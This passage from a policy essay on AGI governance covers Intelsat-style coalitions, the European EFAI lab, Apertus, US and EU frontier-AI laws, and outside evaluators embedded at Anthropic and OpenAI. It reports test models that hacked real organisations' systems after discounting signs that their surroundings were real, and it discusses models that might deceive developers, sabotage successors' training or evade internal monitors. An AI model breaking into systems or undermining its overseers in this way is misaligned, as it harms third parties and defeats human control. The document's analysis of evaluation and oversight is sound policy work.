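*Compute for Good* recommends starting more modestly, by testing the CERN idea at the EU's AI Factories, centres built around public supercomputers. It also recommends giving the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, its own computing time to evaluate frontier systems. This second recommendation would spend public money on scrutiny instead of development. It would probably be much cheaper, and it could begin before Europe has a frontier laboratory.

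### What Intelsat's members bought

MacAskill and Hadshar chose Intelsat as a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because they expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce. The United States set up Intelsat with a group of mostly Western allies in 1964, although it already led the world in satellites and rockets and so could have gone ahead alone.

Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, held the American stake of 61 per cent. Western European countries together started with 30.5 per cent, and Australia, Canada and Japan with 8.5 per cent. Members paid and voted in these proportions. For an important decision, the Americans needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Australia, Canada and Japan could not supply enough, so the Europeans could hold up a decision if they voted together, though they could never impose one. The founding agreement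 put the capital cost at $200 million, or roughly $2 billion today.

The allies did not much like American control. Comsat owned most of the network and managed it, and American firms won most of the early contracts. Agreements that took effect in 1973 based each member's stake on how much it used the satellites, capped any member's votes on the board at 40 per cent, and eventually gave Intelsat its own management. The Soviet Union stayed out and started a rival network called Intersputnik. Intelsat became an ordinary private company in 2001.

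An AGI project along these lines would give the United States a reason to join that equal voting, as at CERN, would not. The United States could keep a majority of the votes, at least at first, while other countries shared the cost. Its allies would get access to the system and some say in how it developed. Several of them could contribute more than money, including the Netherlands and Japan, which make machines that every advanced chip factory needs.

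The 1973 agreements offer limited reassurance to minority partners in an AGI project. The Europeans got better terms after nine years because they could build their own satellites or withhold their business, and a communications network gave the Americans no way to overrule them. If AGI gave its majority owner an overwhelming military and economic advantage, the minority might never get a second negotiation, so they would need strong protections from the start. One possibility is to encrypt the model's weights and divide the key, so that no country could run the model without the others.

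Intelsat's voting system also doesn't protect outsiders. That mattered little for satellites, whose failure could at worst cut off telephone calls, but an AGI could kill people in countries with no vote. Members would have reason to inspect the work because an accident would harm them too, but as owners they would also profit from an early success. China would presumably stay outside and continue its own projects.

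### Would one Western project be safer?

A coalition that built AGI this way might merge the leading Western projects into one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, a colleague at Forethought, examines whether that would be an improvement, considering the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

Like a purely American project, a merger would end the race among the companies but might worsen the race with China. It might also make that race safer, if pooling chips put the project far enough ahead that it could slow down. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, going from five teams to two can reduce the danger even if the remaining teams are more hostile, which gives some support to merging.

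Merging AI projects into one could also either strengthen or weaken security. A single project could spend more on protecting itself, but it would be the obvious target, and foreign spies or saboteurs might attack it earlier and with more determination. A government could give several companies the same protection, so security alone is not a good reason to merge them.

It is much clearer that a single Western project would concentrate power. Today a customer can leave one AI company for another, and an unhappy researcher can take a job with a competitor. With only one project, neither would have an alternative in the West. That project would probably have closer ties to the American government, and the rest of the world would probably have less access to advanced AI.

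Hadshar and Davidson thought it very unclear whether merging AGI projects into one would be good overall, and considered it more useful to make either arrangement safer than to campaign for a single project. That seems sensible unless one is already confident about the size of the risks. Someone who expects, as Yudkowsky does, that a race will kill everyone should accept a good deal of concentrated power to avoid it, but someone who puts that risk at 1 per cent should worry more about who runs the single project. International ownership would reduce the danger of abuse because several governments would have to cooperate to misuse the system, though it would help less if one government held most of the votes.

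### The case for decentralised safety

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann look for ways to reduce these risks without putting anyone in charge. They describe civilisation as an existing superintelligence, made up of people and machines, that is far cleverer than any individual and has no single goal. They argue that because much of what people do together is voluntary, society tends, imperfectly, towards changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. They would strengthen this tendency rather than try to replace it with a designed goal.

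Their more practical argument is that confining the first AGI would not keep people safe for long. Knowledge of how to build one would spread, and others would build and release their own. These AGIs would look for weaknesses in the computers around them. Any rules that society set for AGIs would have to run on the same computers, so the rules would be only as secure as those computers' software. A world safe against AGI must therefore already be safe against hackers.

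According to Peterson and colleagues, computer scientists have known most of the techniques needed for secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. In capability-based security, for example, a program can use only the files and functions for which it holds a specific permission, so an attacker who takes over one program gains little else. But trillions of dollars' worth of existing software is built on weaker foundations. Peterson and colleagues want secure systems to be developed alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes. They compare this to building codes that require owners to strengthen a house against earthquakes when they renovate it, without forcing anyone to knock it down.

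Peterson and colleagues also propose a way to watch for dangerous activity without creating a surveillance state. Automated monitors would watch the outside world and each other, and reveal information to people only if they detected something on a list agreed in advance. The designers would work in the open, and rival countries would switch the system on at the same moment. They had weapons made with advanced nanotechnology in mind, but MAGIC's members have a similar problem. Each would want to know that the others weren't running illegal training, without letting them see all its own legitimate research.

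Better computer security would be useful under any of the plans, because even MAGIC's ban could fail, but it is less convincing as a substitute for controlling development. Voluntary exchange does not restrain a developer who puts people at risk without their consent, and secure software won't stop an AGI that can persuade or pay somebody to help it. Replacing the world's software would also take a long time, and Peterson and colleagues themselves expect that after a disastrous attack, organisations would probably spend even more on familiar defences that don't work. AI that finds and fixes flaws could speed up the work, but the Firefox experiment showed that it can help attackers just as quickly.

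Peterson and colleagues apply the same thinking to wealth. They suggest gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space so that everyone owns some capital, because the owners of capital will receive most of the gains if AGI makes human labour nearly worthless. Unlike MAGIC's benefit-sharing, this plan would not need a committee to divide the profits every year, but a court or government would still have to recognise and defend the rights.

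### The European Future AI Lab

Nobody has built MAGIC or an Intelsat for AGI, but Europe has announced something closer to a small CERN for AI. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. The Élysée, the French president's office, says in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) that the seven countries and the European Commission will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory.

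The EFAI laboratory will start with more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It is meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years, so private backers are supplying most of the money. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the seven participating governments have not yet settled exactly what each will contribute.

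The main public contribution is supercomputer time. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts this at 100 million GPU-hours a year. GPUs are the chips developers use to train AI, and this amount equals about 11,400 of them running continuously. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the time would be worth $200 million a year, a little more than the private backers' average annual contribution. If the GPU-hours figure is right, the public is paying about half the real cost.

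A laboratory of this size cannot overtake the leading companies by doing the same work with fewer chips. Le Fil IA reports that the laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. An earlier MLex report, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, lists similar priorities, including AI that can act independently, for a planned non-profit laboratory that appears to be EFAI's forerunner.

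This is a sensible choice for a small laboratory, but if EFAI discovered and published a method that made powerful AI possible with 11,000 chips, many other groups could afford to use it. Limits on computing power, including MAGIC's, would then not cover some of the most dangerous projects. Bostrom had the same concern about openness in cases where only one missing insight holds AGI back.

Le Fil IA describes the laboratory as open and non-profit. An open laboratory might publish only its papers, or it might also release its weights, data and safety tests. Neither label gives outsiders the right to inspect unfinished work, and European law may not guarantee outside scrutiny either. The EU's AI Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, so the laboratory could do some of its riskiest work before the Act applied. Once the Act did apply, the Commission would be enforcing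 it against a laboratory the Commission had helped to launch. EFAI's founders could address both problems by requiring independent safety reviews in its charter.

*Frontier AI Initiative*, CFG's analysis of the earlier plan, argues that a public-private non-profit would be shielded from commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish", and could try new kinds of research that profit-seeking companies have less reason to pursue. But the plan also called for handing successful projects to business once "private capital can take over". OpenAI began as a non-profit for similar reasons and turned to investors when its research became expensive. A successful European project could face the same pressures as soon as it left the laboratory, when it would also be most worth inspecting.

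The Commission is also trying another approach. On 13 February 2026, it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for funding to train one frontier model, in a joint announcement with EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs Europe's shared supercomputers. The model must have at least 400 billion parameters, and the winner must publish its weights and architecture, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. This publication requirement gives the public a much firmer guarantee of openness than the label "open" does. Universities can take part, but a European-controlled company has to lead.

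### Apertus

Switzerland has already gone further than the Grand Challenge requires. In September 2025, the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus (Latin for "open"), a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, in more than 1,000 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English.

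Apertus's developers published the model's weights, its training code, the methods for assembling its data, and copies of the model from different stages of training. Anyone may use Apertus commercially. The developers left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even if the owners asked after the text was collected. They also changed the training method to make the model less likely to repeat long passages word for word.

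This material lets researchers study Apertus in ways that most open-weight models don't allow. If Apertus answers a test question correctly, they can check whether the question was in its training data. If it gives out dangerous information, they can look for the source in that data, remove it and retrain the smaller version to see whether that helps. They can also compare the saved copies to find out when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. This is probably the closest anyone has come to Yudkowsky's flight recorder in a model of this size, although it records the training in far less detail than he wanted.

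Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out. This limits what researchers can learn from it, because some dangerous abilities may appear only in stronger systems. It also makes the model's openness easier to defend, since criminals could already download better models.

The technical report for Apertus estimates that the larger version would take about 90 days to train on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million chip-hours. EFAI's reported allowance would be enough for about eleven such runs a year. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $18 million. The full cost was higher because the developers also had to pay staff, prepare data and run experiments. The Swiss programme behind Apertus received 20 million francs from the country's federal institutes of technology, in addition to computing time. The training run used about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so even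 this modest university model would have been illegal under MAGIC's limit.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2025. At that rate, it would match the cost of renting Apertus's chips in less than two hours and EFAI's first billion euros in about five days. Some of Alphabet's money goes to search, video and cloud customers, so the comparison overstates the gap in AI research spending, though the gap would still be large. Even CFG's larger plan, at €10 to 12 billion a year, would have about an eighth of what Alphabet spent.

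A government that wants its own frontier laboratory therefore needs far more money, a much larger coalition or a cheaper way to build AI. Testing other developers' models costs much less. If EFAI set aside a tenth of its reported computing time for independent safety research, outside researchers would have 10 million chip-hours a year, more than it took to train Apertus. They would still need companies' permission to examine private models.

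## Outside scrutiny of private laboratories by law and by agreement

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure from the developers of the strongest AI models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. How much either approach can achieve depends first on what the evaluators get to see.

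### What each level of access reveals

An evaluator with an ordinary account can see only how a model responds. Stephen Casper and colleagues called this black-box access in 2024 and argued that it was not enough for a rigorous audit. One bad answer shows that a model can fail, but good answers are much weaker evidence that it won't. If an evaluator runs 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. At that rate, a company whose agents take ten million actions a day would have about 3,000 failures a day.

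Even this assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, doubts that it does, because a model may notice it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also objects to the timing of most tests. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders try early versions of its models before release, but by then its own staff may have used a model for months. During that time, a model working against its developer could interfere with its successor's training. Much also depends on whether the company monitors all of its agents, which testing the model alone won't reveal.

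Internal documents let an evaluator check a company's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers knew what the public version left out. They still relied on Anthropic to be honest about what it gave them, and a company determined to mislead them could probably have done so.

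In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about AI automating AI research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR could show from the documents that the argument was weak, but finding the right answer would require better data.

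With access to the weights, evaluators can remove the safeguards from a copy of the model and measure what it could do without them. This matters most if someone might steal the weights or the company plans to release them. The company can keep the weights on its own machines and let the evaluators run the experiments there.

Evaluators who can talk to staff and see unfinished work learn about the company as well as the model. They can ask why a team abandoned a test, or try to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own agents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. According to METR, both exercises uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies' own engineers had missed. Finding them required access that customers don't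 have.

Access doesn't make an evaluator competent, though. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, made this point about METR's work at Anthropic, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A test is hard to repeat if it used an unreleased model that only one outside group has seen.

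### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have a reason not to report what it finds. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have their pollution audited each year by a private firm that they chose and paid. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on an experiment with several hundred plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually did.

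For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Later they added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fixed fee alone.

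Smoke is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI system. An inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. That makes it harder to catch an AI auditor who biases the result, so independence probably matters more for AI than it did in Gujarat. METR and some other evaluators refuse payment from the companies they assess, but those companies still choose who evaluates them.

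### What the laws require

None of the four main laws requires a developer to get a licence before training a model.

| Law | Who is covered | What developers must disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and critical incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency office receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law |
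| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California and New York | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | A summary of the training data, technical documents on request, and serious incidents | The European Commission, which can test models itself or appoint experts to do it |

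California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, 3 per cent is $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of sales even for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. The American laws therefore depend mainly on companies wanting to avoid a public dispute with a state.

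California's compute threshold is a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Its revenue threshold is odder, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale could train one of the world's most powerful models and be exempt from most of the law. The revenue threshold protects small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger when the product is still in development.

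SB 53 covers some work the public never sees. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban on such statements is hard to enforce unless someone can compare a company's public statements with its private evidence, and California does not require an outside audit.

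The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own framework, which is much easier than certifying that a model is safe. But a company could pass by committing to little in its framework. If developers choose and pay the auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, the Gujarat results suggest that regulators should repeat some of the auditors' work.

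The European Commission has the strongest powers of the four, since it can demand access to a model, including its source code, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It needs qualified people to use these powers. METR already gives technical help to the Commission's AI Office, so some of the same experts may both advise the regulator and work inside the companies.

### Models that left their tests

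In the summer of 2026, several developers admitted that models they were testing had broken into real organisations' computers. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued their tasks. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. British government testers separately reported another case involving an Anthropic model.

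OpenAI published a report in August on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. METR later did a brief independent investigation of how those agents had reasoned and worked together. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

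So the public learned about most of these cases from the developers, with some help from journalists and one government. But a company can only disclose what it has noticed, and nobody knows how many similar cases remain undiscovered. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, writes that from late August a new case of agents exceeding their instructions emerged every week or two. Some of the stories he links to concern OpenAI agents that reached the open internet without the company's knowledge.

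Outside evaluators run risky tests too. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone.

The incidents also expose a gap in the state laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophe and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a company's servers may not qualify if it injures nobody and doesn't try to deceive its developer. The cases Anthropic described seem close to that. A legislature could close the gap by requiring a report whenever a model enters a system without the system owner's permission, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

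European officials have been more active. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps by the end of the month.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that these tests are therefore exempt. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they never intended to test in the real world, and the Commission could answer that real organisations were hacked. If the companies prevail, the Act may not apply to some of the most dangerous work until after it is finished.

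### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The incidents increased the demand for people who could watch models during development. METR had already tried this on a smaller scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so.

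Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR's team had started work. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

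METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers about a redaction and say whether it thinks it was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. This protection is useful because a company that classed an embarrassing fact as an architecture detail to hide it would risk a public complaint.

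However, these staff don't have the same legal position as employees. California's whistleblower rules protect a developer's own employees who work on serious risks, so they probably don't protect someone on METR's payroll who works in Anthropic's office. The contract has to provide that protection.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. Between them, the four groups will examine OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them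 to delay publication.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. The first question requires access to training, because a finished model doesn't reveal which rewards shaped it.

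The terms for Transluce are narrower, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff members. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

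OpenAI does not allow Transluce to publish results about internal-only models. This removes much of the public benefit of inside access, since outsiders can already test the released models to some extent. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because the Foundation appoints the company's directors, the committee is well placed to act on unfavorable findings, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

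Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to invite them voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. That may be right, but the accord is weaker than Altman's promise because companies agreed only to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second, broader assessment in early 2027, which should show whether the limits were temporary.

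### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The most informative result so far came from Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. The size of this speedup affects how long regulators would have to react to a takeoff, and it is hard to infer from a company's sales or public announcements.

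The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no money but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP reported that the company was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

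| Measurement | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The range runs from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which would mean Anthropic was making almost three years of its former progress every year. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers' models are included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

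METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the overall speed has doubled, AI would have added roughly eight-tenths of a year's progress to each year. METR is very uncertain about this estimate, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

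Inside access affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that one model was a sudden jump and the underlying rate of progress had not changed. The data on unreleased models make that argument much harder to believe. Under the publication rule OpenAI set for Transluce, METR could not have used those data publicly.

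Even so, METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who would have interpreted that evidence differently can't dispute METR's reading of it.

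The terms of this assessment were also weaker than those announced in October. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, while the new agreement limits redactions to the fixed categories. METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The next assessment will therefore be a better test of what employee-like access can produce.

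### How the company's report differed

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

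METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it gave a firm answer where the company was unsure. An outsider could have noticed this only by comparing the public and private versions. A state would need to make the same sort of comparison to enforce a law against misleading statements.

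The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes about her colleagues' report as a reader, said it looked as though Anthropic had crossed it.

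Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's review may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. Either way, investors and the public got a clearer statement in November than they had in August.

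### The problem of capture

Before METR's staff had moved in, the arrangement's harshest critic argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not (Gyges, 2026). METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such close personal ties.

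Gyges also examines METR's financial support. He thinks its free use of AI companies' models is worth millions of dollars. METR has also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded that programme, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects the funders always meant the RAND money for METR but admits he can't prove it.

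The social ties are a weakness, even though METR is candid about them. The financial objection is less convincing, because an evaluator has to run a company's models to test them, and somebody must provide the computing power. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should reduce its reliance on any one supporter, although that depends on who the donors are.

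METR's record is some evidence that it is independent. It told the public that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not support its conclusion, and that another could have been clearer about the most important number. The finding of rapid acceleration is weaker evidence, because Amodei had been warning of the same thing since September. METR would face a harder test if it found something that threatened a profitable release.

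Gyges's point about numbers is harder to answer. He puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they can't watch the whole company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests having the developer state specific safety claims, which a small team of evaluators would try to verify or disprove. This gives the team a definite task, but it lets the developer decide where they look first. METR's assessment of research speed was valuable partly because it went beyond reviewing the company's own argument.

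Governments could reduce the conflict of interest by adapting the approach used in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a common fund, a public body would choose the evaluators, and a second group would repeat part of their work. An independent second group would be hard to find. If only a few dozen people understand these systems well enough, most of them probably know each other, and some will have worked for the companies.

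### Trade secrets and security

Anthropic's reason for its redactions deserves some weight. A detailed account of how it uses AI to speed up research could help its rivals catch up, and a closer race might be more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, and an outsider can't tell whether a particular one is meant to protect safety or profits.

One answer is to show the evidence to more people without publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Members of Congress could then read the complete assessment in private and bring in scientists to check METR's interpretation. A subpoena would be slower than an agreement with the company, and Congress might leak the evidence, but people Anthropic did not choose would have seen it.

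Every extra person with access also gives spies another way in. METR had two security problems in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, someone probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

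Six evaluators add little to the risk at a company with thousands of employees, especially if they use the company's equipment on its premises, as they do at Anthropic. The larger danger is that a thief who broke into METR, which now works with several competing laboratories, might learn secrets from all of them. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (METR 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits the damage one careless or dishonest employee could do, but it also means that fewer colleagues can question a finding before METR publishes it.

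### No power to stop

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners, whom American regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Both arrangements give outsiders desks and laptops inside the company. But a bank cannot make its examiners leave, and their agencies can order it to change its practices, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement. METR has more freedom to publish than bank regulators, who usually have to keep their examination reports secret.

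Legal powers only help if somebody uses them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had been too slow to make the bank fix them. If METR found comparable problems at Anthropic, it could at least warn the public, as far as the redactions allowed. A warning could lead customers to leave, employees to resign or legislators to act, though none of these would happen quickly.

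The inspectors in Hibbard's plan could have denied a project a licence. No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has that authority, and none of the four laws gives it to an auditor. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but that does much less to restrain a company that uses the model privately to build the next one.

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that no review board could judge whether a design was safe. METR measured how fast research was moving, not whether a design was safe, and compared the result with a threshold that Anthropic had written itself. A contract or a law could let the evaluator decide when a company has crossed such a threshold, and require the company to begin its promised precautions that day. At present Anthropic makes that decision. In November it announced that it had crossed the threshold, months after the models that METR thought might already have done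 so.
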